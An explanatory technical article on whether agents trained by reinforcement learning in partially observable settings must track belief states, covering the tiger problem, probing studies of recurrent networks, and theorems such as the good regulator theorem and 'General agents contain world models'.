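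The tiger problem with one decision left shows how much ε can depend on the goal. Suppose the agent has heard at most three growls and remembers only which side has had more. If that is the left, its belief that the tiger is there could be 0.85, 0.970 or 0.995. With a penalty of 100, opening the right door is then worth between −6.5 and 9.4. The best single estimate is 1.45, which can be off by 7.95, so ε is 7.95 and the bound on the loss, 2ε, is 15.9. The agent actually loses at most 5.5, when it opens the door after a single growl. With a penalty of 5, the same memory gives an ε of 1.08 and a bound of 2.2, and the agent loses nothing.

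A learner can try to reduce both errors. Subramanian and colleagues add λε² + (1 − λ)δ² to a recurrent network's training loss, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Sinha and Mahajan report that this significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated mazes of a standard set of tests. They also cite an argument for dropping the reward term, which is that the network is already learning how much reward each action will bring. The added loss would then not involve reward, but the goal could still shape the summary through the rest of the training.

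*Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) calls these summaries "self-predictive" representations. *AURA* (2026) applies the same two conditions to a robot's memory.

### When the summary is not sufficient

Most networks come with no guarantee that either error is small. Sinha and Mahajan use the term "agent state" for any summary that an agent can update from the previous summary, its last action and the new observation, whether or not the summary is sufficient. Examples include a stack of the most recent observations and the activations of a recurrent network. Unlike a belief, such a summary doesn't require the agent to know T and O.

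If the agent state is an information state, a fixed rule that gives one action for each summary can be optimal. If not, the agent may do better with a rule that changes over time or chooses at random. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent moves along a row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula implies that an agent that always does the same thing in cells that look alike can earn at most about 4.0. An agent that counts its steps can follow the right sequence of actions and earn 10. In another example, the agent sees nothing, and its best fixed rule is to choose one of two actions with probability about 0.39.

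Sinha and Mahajan explain this by comparing the forgetful agent to a team, since its later decisions can't draw on everything it knew earlier. The problem is then one of decentralised control, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample, even though there is only one agent. The belief now depends on the policy, which no longer cancels out.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last growl. If it always listens a fixed number of times, a last growl from the left means the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Suppose instead that it opens the left door as soon as it hears a growl from the right, and otherwise listens again. If it is still listening, every growl so far came from the left. Averaged over the moments when its memory holds "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.970. The agent stores the same thing and updates it by the same rule in both cases,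 but its policy changes how likely the tiger is to be on the left given that memory.

In Q-learning, an agent estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, proved that a common form of it converges even when the agent state is insufficient, which they say is generally true of recurrent networks. The resulting estimates depend on the policy the agent followed while gathering experience, whereas with an information state they would not. So two networks could share an update rule and still need different translations from activations to beliefs, because their goals had led them to act differently. A probe fitted to one network's histories could be wrong on the other's.

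### Exchanging belief for cost

An agent can also act optimally on a distorted belief, as long as its costs are distorted to match. If the agent multiplies the weight of one hidden state by k and divides every cost in that state by k, the expected cost of each action, which is the sum of b(s)c(s, a) over all states, stays the same because k cancels. Rescaling the weights to sum to one then multiplies every action's expected cost by the same number, so the agent ranks the actions as before. The same holds for multi-step plans if the plan's total cost from each starting state replaces c(s, a).

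Suppose the agent has to open one of the two doors. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is 10 if the tiger is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, and opening the safe door has no penalty. An agent that correctly believes the tiger is on the left with probability b should open the left door only if 10b is less than 1 − b, which means that the odds of "left" are below 1/10.

A second agent treats the two mistakes as equally bad but multiplies the odds of "left" by ten, which adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the log odds. It opens the left door if these inflated odds are below 1, which is the same condition as the first agent's.

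| Net growls | Correct belief in "left" | Shifted belief in "left" | Door that both agents open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 from the right | 0.030 | 0.237 | left |
| 1 from the right | 0.150 | 0.638 | right |
| none | 0.500 | 0.909 | right |
| 1 from the left | 0.850 | 0.983 | right |

Because the tiger never moves, the second agent could start at 0.909 instead of 0.5 and then use the ordinary filter. A researcher could not tell the two agents apart from the doors they opened for this goal, however long the record. An ordinary linear probe wouldn't help either. If the researcher trained one on each network to read off the correct log-odds, both probes would fit perfectly, because the constant term would absorb the 2.30.

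A second goal can distinguish the two networks. Suppose the researcher makes the penalties for the two mistakes equal and gives both networks the new penalties. The network with the correct belief only has to update its penalties, and it then opens the left door after hearing one more growl from the right than from the left. If the other network keeps its shifted belief, it still waits for a difference of two, so its behaviour reveals the error in its belief. It could instead remove the shift when the goal changes and choose correctly under both goals. But its belief would then depend on the goal, and a probe fitted under the old goal would give the new log-odds with an error of 2.30.

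## From 2018: what networks trained on reward retain about the hidden state

A network can act well whether it keeps the full belief, a smaller summary that suits its goal, or a distorted belief that it compensates for in how it values outcomes. We can't tell from theory alone which of these training will produce. In 2018 Igl and colleagues designed a recurrent network with a structure for representing beliefs. Other researchers have since trained ordinary recurrent networks on reward and examined what the networks retain about the hidden state.

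### Why training on reward might produce a filter

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, pointed out that a filter and a recurrent network have updates of the same form:

b′ = f(b, a, o)  and  h′ = u(h, a, o)

Here f is the filter and h is the network's vector of activations. Machine learning researchers call h the network's "hidden state", but this section uses that phrase for the state of the world and calls h the network's memory. Because the belief is sufficient, a network could estimate the best expected future reward perfectly by learning f as its update and then mapping each belief to a value for each action. A filter would therefore work, but a smaller summary might work just as well for the network's particular goal.

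In the tiger problem, a single unit can store the log odds of "left" exactly by keeping a running total. Each growl from the left adds 1.73, and each growl from the right subtracts 1.73. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. If the hidden state changes deterministically, a linear recurrent network can reproduce the logarithms of the belief's weights exactly. If it changes almost deterministically, a second linear filter can identify the true state with an error that shrinks towards zero. When actions affect the state, the update has to vary with the action. These results describe what a linear memory can hold and don't show that training on reward will lead a network to store it.

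### How much a memory reveals about a belief

Lambrechts and colleagues measured mutual information, which is the average amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y with finitely many values, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

It is zero when X and Y are independent, and one bit is as much as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

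After an agent in the tiger problem hears two growls, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.970 or 0.030, with probability 0.3725 each, or 0.5, with probability 0.255. Learning which of these three beliefs the agent holds provides 1.56 bits of information on average.

| What the network remembers | Information about the belief, in bits |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 |
| the last growl | 0.745 |
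| the net count of growls | 1.56 |
| both growls, in order | 1.56 |

The last two rows are equal because anyone with the full record can work out the belief. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that filters its observations from one that merely records them. It also doesn't change if the network reversibly rescales or shifts the belief. A high score is at best evidence that the network retains the information needed to work out the belief.

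With large networks, researchers have to estimate from samples how much information the memory contains about the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish matching pairs of memories and beliefs from mismatched ones. The better the second network does, the more information the memory must contain, so the method in principle gives a lower bound on that information.

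A linear probe is simpler, because it predicts the belief as a weighted sum of activations. Researchers usually report R², the share of the belief's variation that the probe accounts for on new data. Even a perfect score can be ambiguous. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests prediction-trained models on 40 random processes, including one whose beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. A linear probe can't be used to determine which of the two a model tracks. In networks trained on reward, expected reward can be confused with a belief in the same way, as it was in the tiger problem.

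### Bandits and odours

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared whole computations rather than single activations. In meta-training, a network faces a new task in each episode and must adapt to it using its memory. The researchers used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps, and trained on reward only in the bandit tasks. In these, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms whose average rewards it doesn't know. If each choice simply succeeds or fails, an optimal agent only has to remember how many successes and failures each arm has produced.

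The researchers compared a trained network with an optimal agent by giving both the same inputs and learning a map from one's memory to the other's. They then checked whether the translated memories matched the real ones and led to equally good outputs. This resembles checking whether one computer program can replace another at every step.

The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal agents. Translating from the network to the optimal agent worked well, but translating back sometimes gave the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect the networks stored more information than they needed. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, but a network might store them differently, since nothing in the training rewarded merging them.

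In the bandit tasks, untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's memory about as well as trained ones did, which weakens the match as evidence. A large random network tends to give each history its own pattern of activity, from which a flexible map can recover the counts. The networks' outputs are therefore an important part of the comparison. Bandits are also a poor test of whether beliefs are independent of goals, because changing the arms' rewards changes the evidence as well as the goal.

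Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied networks that predict reward but don't act. They simulated experiments in which mice smelled an odour and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came, and in the other it never came on 10% of trials. The hidden state in the second version includes whether a drink is still coming. After two seconds without a drink, the probability that none is coming has risen from 10% to about 21%.

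The researchers trained 12 networks of 50 units on each version to estimate discounted future reward. They then fitted a linear probe for the belief, which assigns a probability to each of 25 states.

| | R² before training | R² after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drink on every trial | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Drink on 90% of trials | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The networks were trained to output only one number, the expected future reward, but after training they held more information about the belief than that number could. They didn't need this extra information to estimate reward. Networks with just two units also estimated it accurately, although the belief was much harder to read out from them. The researchers could also get good estimates of both reward and belief from carefully initialised random networks by training only the final readout.

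Hennig and colleagues therefore also compared how the activity changed over time. In these tasks, a belief should take longer to settle after an odour than after a drink. The activity did so in every trained 50-unit network, but not in the untrained ones. This is better evidence than a high R² of something like a filter, because a random network that only retains its recent inputs would fail the test. But the test covers only one aspect of the update, and the goal was always to predict the same kind of reward.

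### Mazes and mountains

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to act, using Q-learning. The networks received past actions and observations but not rewards, so they couldn't use rewards as evidence about the state. The researchers tested five types of recurrent unit, with four training runs for each setting, and repeatedly estimated how much information the network's memory contained about the exact or approximate belief.

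In the T-maze, a signal at the start shows the agent whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The squares in between all look alike. The agent gets a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for bumping into a wall. The researchers used corridors of 50 and 100 steps, and a version of the shorter one in which the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time.

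In Mountain Hike, the agent takes noisy steps across a two-dimensional map. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the summit, and its reward at each step is its actual relative altitude, which is always negative. The best route follows the ridges to the top as quickly as possible. In a harder version, the agent also can't observe which of four directions it is facing. Because the agent could be in infinitely many positions, the researchers approximated the belief with a set of sampled states.

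Information about the belief and total reward both tended to rise during training:

| Setting | Linear correlation of return with information | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, hidden direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-step maze, no network whose hidden state held less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the best possible return. The agent can be on any of 51 squares before it enters an arm, and the treasure can be in either of two places, so there are 102 possible states, and identifying one takes log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits. The best networks held about 6.5 bits, almost the full belief.

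The agent doesn't need most of this information to choose its actions. If its moves never fail, it can walk right until it sees the junction, so it only has to remember one bit, the direction of the treasure. But Q-learning also trains the network to estimate how much reward lies ahead. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 4 at the junction and 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or 1.46, at the start. To get every value right, the network has to keep track of its position. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that estimating values usually requires a richer summary than acting does. They expected similar results from methods that train the policy directly, but did not test those methods.

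The number of bits also doesn't show which information a network retains. In the 50-step maze, a network that always retained its square but lost the signal would score 5.67 bits, above the 5-bit mark, and would still turn the wrong way half the time. The correlation is therefore consistent with good performance depending on particular parts of the belief rather than on a certain amount of it.

Even when the agents had to choose some or all of their actions at random, their memory came to hold more information about the belief as training progressed, though it held less when more of the actions were random. The networks had therefore learned more than a record of the best route. Random exploration during training probably helped, because it exposed them to a wider range of histories.

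### Hidden variables that don't affect reward

Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden variables that had no effect on reward or on the original problem. Each variable followed a random walk, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. A complete belief would include the probable value of every added variable, just as the full belief in the tiger problem includes the state of an audible lamp.

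During training, the networks gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. This happened in both the T-maze and Mountain Hike, and with the different types of recurrent unit. In the T-maze, both changes continued long after the network had found the best policy.

This is evidence against the idea that training on reward produces a fully goal-independent belief. The filter for the whole problem tracks the random walks whether or not they matter to the goal, so a network learning this filter should have become better at tracking them. Instead, the networks moved towards a summary that suits the goal, which is what value-directed compression is designed to produce.

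The irrelevant information did not disappear, however. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about the walks. Some of what remained may have come from the latest readings rather than from any filtering. For these walks, the correct filter soon settles to

new estimate = 0.38 × old estimate + 0.62 × latest reading

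so a network that retained only the latest reading would know a lot about the belief. An untrained network could easily do this, which may also be why the information was high to begin with.

The experiment shows that reward affects which parts of the belief a network retains, but not whether the goal changes the rule for updating those parts. Two networks could track position in the maze by the same method even if only one of them also tracked the walks.

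### When reward fails to teach the state

In the T-maze without random moves, an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done is never uncertain about its state. All the problems in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) have this property. The agent faces a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another whenever it receives a symbol. The agent sees every symbol but not the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. Its only reward is 1, received if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

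Allchin stresses that this is not belief-tracking, because the state is a known function of the observed history, which leaves the agent no uncertainty. The experiments therefore test whether reward teaches a network to compute and remember a fact, which is easier in principle than tracking a probability.

Because the machine is known, Allchin could divide each agent's success rate by the best possible one. In parity, for example, the agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even at the end. Only the last symbol matters, because it can make any earlier count even. An agent that has kept count always succeeds if it chooses that symbol, and succeeds half the time if chance chooses it. The two cases are equally likely, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its score is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

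A linear probe tested whether the state could be read from the network's activations. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Networks of the same kind learned to identify the state perfectly when Allchin trained them on the correct answers, so a lack of capacity does not explain a low score after training on reward.

The training method made a large difference. A2C is a simple method that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. PPO is a stronger method that reuses each batch of experience several times and limits how much the policy changes at once. The table gives their results on parity and on a second task, in which the agent succeeds if the symbols form a binary number divisible by 3. In all these runs, each action received credit for the final reward.

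| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: score | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Random play scores 0.48 on the second task, so A2C at first learned almost nothing on either task. With longer training, it solved the second task but not parity. Two researchers could therefore train the same kind of network toward the same goal and reach opposite conclusions about whether networks trained on reward learn the hidden state.

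Parity belongs to a class called permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Different states therefore stay different after the same input, so the agent has to keep distinguishing them. By contrast, the state of a machine that accepts whenever the last symbol is 0 depends only on that symbol. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five PPO networks on each. An automaton failed the probe test if the probes recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state.

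| Type of automaton | Number tested | Failed the probe test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | 103 | 86 |
| Other | 50 | 20 |

Most of the 106 failing automata also earned poor reward. Their median score was 0.48, and only two scored 0.85 or more. Networks could earn high reward without a readable state, but this was rare. More often, they failed to learn the state and did badly as a result.

Allchin suggests, only as a possible explanation, that the networks had trouble telling which of their early actions mattered. In parity, one later random symbol makes both final outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did earlier. If the agent controls each symbol with probability one half, the chance that it controls all of the last ten is 1 in 1,024, so an action taken before them gets very little credit or blame. This calculation assumes that later actions ignore what has happened, which is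 roughly true before the agent has learned anything. An agent that already responds to the symbols can avoid the problem.

Permutation automata are also overrepresented in the test set, because Allchin deliberately included many of them. None of the seven automata extracted from records of real processes, such as hospital billing and loan applications, was a permutation automaton, and the networks could learn all seven. Two automata extracted from checksum and divisibility rules were permutation automata, and both were hard for the networks to learn.

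In a five-state counting task, more informative observations raised the probe gap more than an extra training objective did. Allchin added a signal that revealed the current state with some probability and was otherwise random. The gap was 0.14 when the signal never revealed the state and 0.38 when it revealed the state 10% of the time. In the second case, the networks earned 90% of the best possible reward. Training them to predict the signal as well raised these figures to 0.47 and 93%. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds a prediction objective to meta-trained agents and compares their memories with exact beliefs.

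Allchin also found the opposite failure, in which the state is readable but the agent performs badly. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activations to make the network represent a different state. Across five training runs, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in a random direction. In two of the runs, the targeted edits did no better than the random ones. With the same goal and training method, some networks seemed to use the readable state to choose actions and others did not.

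### Changing the goal of a single network

Mikulik, Hennig, Lambrechts and Allchin and their colleagues each trained a network on one goal at a time. Their results bear on whether networks trained on reward retain information about the hidden state, but testing the common rule directly would require varying the goal while keeping the histories the same. Hennig and colleagues point out that a full belief would suit an animal that searches the same place for water when thirsty and food when hungry, but they leave open whether a network with several such goals would learn one.

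A researcher could test this in the tiger problem by giving a network the penalty as an input and playing it the same growls under each penalty. Suppose the network has learned the penalty-dependent counter described earlier, which moves by a half per growl when the penalty is small and by a third when it is large. A probe fitted under the small penalty would double the stored number to recover the net count. Under the large penalty, three growls from the left would bring the stored number to 1, and the same probe would wrongly give a net count of 2. If the network instead stored the net count and changed its threshold with the penalty, a probe fitted under the small penalty would be right under both.

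*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect an agent with many goals to retain more. The agent receives its goal as an input and acts in one of several environments without being told which. If two environments require different actions in the same visible situation and for the same goal, any agent that does nearly as well as possible across all goals and environments must remember something that distinguishes them. Such an agent must therefore remember a hidden fact even if it matters for only one goal. But it could meet this requirement while storing the fact differently for each goal, as the penalty-dependent counter does.

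## From 2021: when good performance requires a belief

In 1965 Åström and Striebel showed that an optimal agent can base its actions on the belief, but not that it has to. An agent with a single fixed goal often doesn't need to. A five-value counter is enough for the tiger problem with a penalty of 100, and the networks that Lambrechts and colleagues trained gradually lost information about variables that didn't affect their reward. Since 2021 several researchers have proved that an agent needs to know or remember more if it has to do well at many goals. Their theorems support different conclusions, and none implies that a network keeps its belief separate from everything else it stores.

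### A bet for every difference in belief

Suppose two histories lead to different beliefs. At least one hidden state must then have a different probability after each history, for example 0.6 after the first and 0.4 after the second. Someone offers the agent a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if the world is in that state. Buying the ticket gains 0.1 on average after the first history and loses 0.1 on average after the second. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to respond to the offer in the same way, so after one of them it does worse than it could.

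The same argument works for any two different beliefs if the bet's price is between the two probabilities. So if an agent responds correctly to every such bet at every price, its memory is enough to work out the belief.

Opening a door in the tiger problem is a bet of this kind, and the penalty determines how confident the agent must be to take it. With one decision left and a penalty of 20, the threshold for opening the right door is 0.63, which separates a belief of 0.5 from one of 0.85. A penalty of 100 raises the threshold to 0.9, which separates 0.85 from 0.970, and a penalty of 540 raises it to 0.98, which separates 0.970 from 0.995. An agent that might face any penalty must therefore distinguish all these beliefs, although no single penalty would require it to.

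This argument leaves open what form the memory takes. A complete recording of the growls would be enough, because the belief can be worked out from it. The argument also assumes that the agent forms its memory before it learns which bet it will face. An agent that knew the bet in advance would only have to remember whether to take it.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that good control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", which has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

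In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means giving it the lowest entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always producing, in that state, whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. Under the best regulator, then, each state leads to only one outcome. Any remaining randomness in the responses doesn't affect the outcome, and Conant and Ashby count it as needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state, which is what they mean by a model of the system.

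This definition lets in trivial models. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, a regulator that responds to every state in the same way would qualify. An agent rewarded only for listening would always listen, and its constant response would count as a model of where the tiger is. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state, so it has no need to infer the state. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a heating system that always kept a room at 40 degrees would get a perfect score.

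*Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their version of the theorem is that when an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model. This is a claim about how the agent can be described, so it doesn't tell us what the agent stores.

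### A goal that arrives late

John Wentworth's objection to the original paper was that its title promised far more than its proof delivered. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first replaced predictability with expected utility and gave the regulator evidence about the state instead of the state itself. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same belief, the regulator faces the same decision problem after both, so it has no reason to respond differently. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore equivalent to one that computes the belief and then acts on it. But this is still the "can" of 1965, because a regulator that behaves as if it computed the belief may not do so. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) builds on this version and lets chance affect the outcome as well.)

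To get from "can" to "must", Wentworth split the information into two parts. The regulator receives the first part and stores something about it. The second part then arrives and determines which "game" the regulator has to play, and the regulator chooses using only its memory and this new information. Wentworth assumed that

1. the regulator chooses optimally,
2. it has to carry information from the first part forward in its memory,
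3. it stores as little information as it can without losing optimality, and
4. for any two beliefs that the first part might produce, at least one possible game calls for different play.

Under these conditions, two pieces of evidence produce the same memory exactly when they produce the same belief. The fourth condition ensures that different beliefs have different memories, because merging them would cause a mistake in some game. The third keeps the memory from being more detailed than the belief, because distinguishing between pieces of evidence that produce the same belief would waste storage.

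For example, suppose the agent in the tiger problem hears three growls, learns the penalty, and then has one decision left. The eight possible histories produce four beliefs.

| Lead after three growls | Belief in "left" | Best action, penalty 20 | Best action, penalty 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 from the left | 0.995 | open right door | open right door |
| 1 from the left | 0.85 | open right door | listen |
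| 1 from the right | 0.15 | open left door | listen |
| 3 from the right | 0.005 | open left door | open left door |

If the penalty is always 20, the agent needs two memory states, one for each side. If it is always 100, the agent needs three. If it could be either, the agent needs four, one for each belief.

The labels of the four memory states are arbitrary and don't contain the probabilities. If the growls were 80% reliable instead of 85%, the beliefs would be 0.985, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.015, but the same four labels and the same actions would be optimal. Someone who saw only the agent's memory and its choices under these two penalties couldn't tell which probabilities were right. Seeing its choices under more penalties would narrow down the probabilities.

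Training doesn't usually push a network to store as little as possible, so a trained network may not meet the theorem's third condition. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained seem to have stored more than they needed. Without the third condition, the memory still has to determine the belief, but it could contain much more.

The theorem also guarantees that the memory doesn't depend on the goal, but only because the agent forms the memory before it knows the goal. An agent told the penalty before it hears the growls could use two memory states for one penalty and three for the other. The argument therefore applies better to a network that reads a long document before it receives a question about it than to one that receives the question first.

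### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an outsider could learn about the world from an agent's choices alone. They assumed that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of things to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

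The researchers estimate the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals that make it bet on them. Suppose the agent can see which square of the four-square corridor it is on, and moving east from the first square works with probability 0.9. The agent's goal is to try this move ten times, and its first action commits it to predicting either that at most r attempts will succeed or that more than r will. When r is 8, "more than 8" has a probability of 0.74, so an optimal agent bets on that. When r is 9, "more than 9" has a probability of 0.35, so the agent switches to "at most 9". The switch shows that the median number of successes is 9 out of 10, which gives an estimate of about 0.9. If the move worked with probability 0.7, the agent would switch at r = 7.

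For a transition with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.9 and a depth of 101, this is 0.042 for an optimal agent and 0.06 for one that may do only half as well as possible. So even an agent that often fails must make choices that accurately reflect the dynamics, as long as it is competent at sufficiently long goals.

Short goals don't have this effect. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

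They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The estimates were still good on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved a similar result for agents that may choose at random and only have to do well on average.

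Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant table listing the right first action for every goal would contain the model in their sense. Because the agent sees the state, it needs no belief about where it is. The theorem recovers T, which a filter needs as an input. They left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

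### When the agent can't see where it is

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only observations and may choose at random. The transition probabilities can still be recovered if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two predictions by coin toss would always do at least half as well as possible, but its choices would reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

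The proof doesn't require the agent to track anything, so this isn't the missing theorem about beliefs. If the agent in the corridor is blindfolded, gets no observations, and has to make the same bet about its first ten attempts to move east from the first square, its best strategy is to commit to the more likely prediction and then move at random. It will eventually make ten such attempts. Each works with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent knows it is making one, so it may win the bet without ever finding out that it has.

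So the agent has to know the 0.9 when it makes its first choice, but it never has to know where it is. After that choice, it could forget everything and still act optimally. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that, on these goals, the optimal agent moves mostly at random and does all its reasoning at the first step.

Cifuentes gives two further reasons for caution. His goals refer to the true states, so someone who can see those states has to judge whether the agent succeeded. If the goals referred only to observations, the theorem would fail. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, an agent could be optimal for all such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. The goals also have no deadline. Moving at random is a slow way to reach a particular square, and he warns that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false.

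He also found that the goals can be much simpler, combining only two alternative sequences instead of the huge number in Richens and colleagues' goals. For example, the agent might choose between betting that a move will work three times in a row and betting that it will fail once. For agents that don't choose at random, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. This makes the assumption of competence easier to satisfy, but the goals still don't test whether the agent remembers its observations.

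### Bets about future observations

Nayebi does test memory. He uses bets on what the agent will observe, as in the predictive states of Littman and colleagues, rather than bets on hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and an event, such as "listen once, and the growl comes from the left". Before the actions take place, the agent reports whether it expects the event, and it succeeds if its report was right.

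The report is a separate output that has no effect on the world. Nayebi argues that this setup loses no generality, because any agent could privately commit to one of two plans before acting. It also simplifies the proof, since a bet can't change the observations that settle it. But the theorems apply only to agents that do well on bets like these, and an agent's ordinary tasks may include few of them.

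Let p be the probability of the event given the history. The margin m is the distance between p and one half, so the better report succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse report with probability w, its chance of success is

½ + m − 2mw

Normalised regret is the shortfall as a share of the best possible chance. Dividing 2mw by ½ + m gives

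regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

| Probability of the event | Margin | Regret if the agent always reports wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely be wrong when the margin is large. For example, if its average regret is 0.03, wrong reports on bets with a margin of at least 0.3 can make up at most 0.03/0.75, or 4%, of all its reports.

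Suppose two histories are equally frequent and end with the same observation, but the event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent that merges them in memory has to report "yes" with the same probability q after both. Its regret is 0.75(1 − q) after the first history and 0.75q after the second, which averages 0.375 for any q. The agent is right half the time, while an agent that kept the histories apart would be right 80% of the time.

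Nayebi's general bound has the same form. Draw a pair of histories and a test at random. Let A be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories and that the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. Then

average regret ≥ A × 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

In the example, A is 1 and γ is 0.3, which gives exactly 0.375. If the agent's average regret were 0.01, A could be at most 0.01/0.375, or about 2.7%. The agent doesn't have to be optimal and may choose at random.

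The bound applies only where the better report changes from "yes" to "no". In the tiger problem, the next growl will come from the left with probability 0.745 after one growl from the left and 0.846 after three. The agent should report "left" both times, so it doesn't need to distinguish the two histories for this test. It does need to distinguish them to give the better report on whether the next four growls will all come from the left, because that probability is 0.444 after one growl and 0.519 after three. But both probabilities are so close to one half that merging the histories causes an average regret of only about 0.037, even if the agent faces this test every time. If only one in a hundred of a network's training tests were of this kind, the network would gain very little by learning the difference.

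The mixture must also include confident bets in both directions. If the event nearly always happened, an agent could report "yes" every time and have low regret without remembering anything, as with the good regulator's constant response.

Because the tests refer to observations, they can't require an agent to remember anything that never affects what it observes, such as the silent lamp in the cellar. Cifuentes's goals could refer to the lamp, but they don't test memory. Nayebi's theorem therefore requires part of a predictive state, which may contain less information than a belief over all the hidden states.

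### Getting the probabilities back

Even perfect reports on these bets don't reveal the agent's probabilities. Nayebi proves this with a world in which a hidden coin has already landed. The agent will see either zeros forever or ones forever from the next step on, and the probability of zeros, r, is greater than one half. For any test, the best report is "yes" if the event includes an endless run of zeros and "no" otherwise. An agent that thinks r is 0.6 and one that thinks it is 0.9 would give the same answers to every test.

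Nayebi solves this by varying the odds. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. It should bet on the event when the event's probability p is above λ, so the value of λ at which it switches to the lottery reveals p. This value plays the same role as the price in the simple betting argument.

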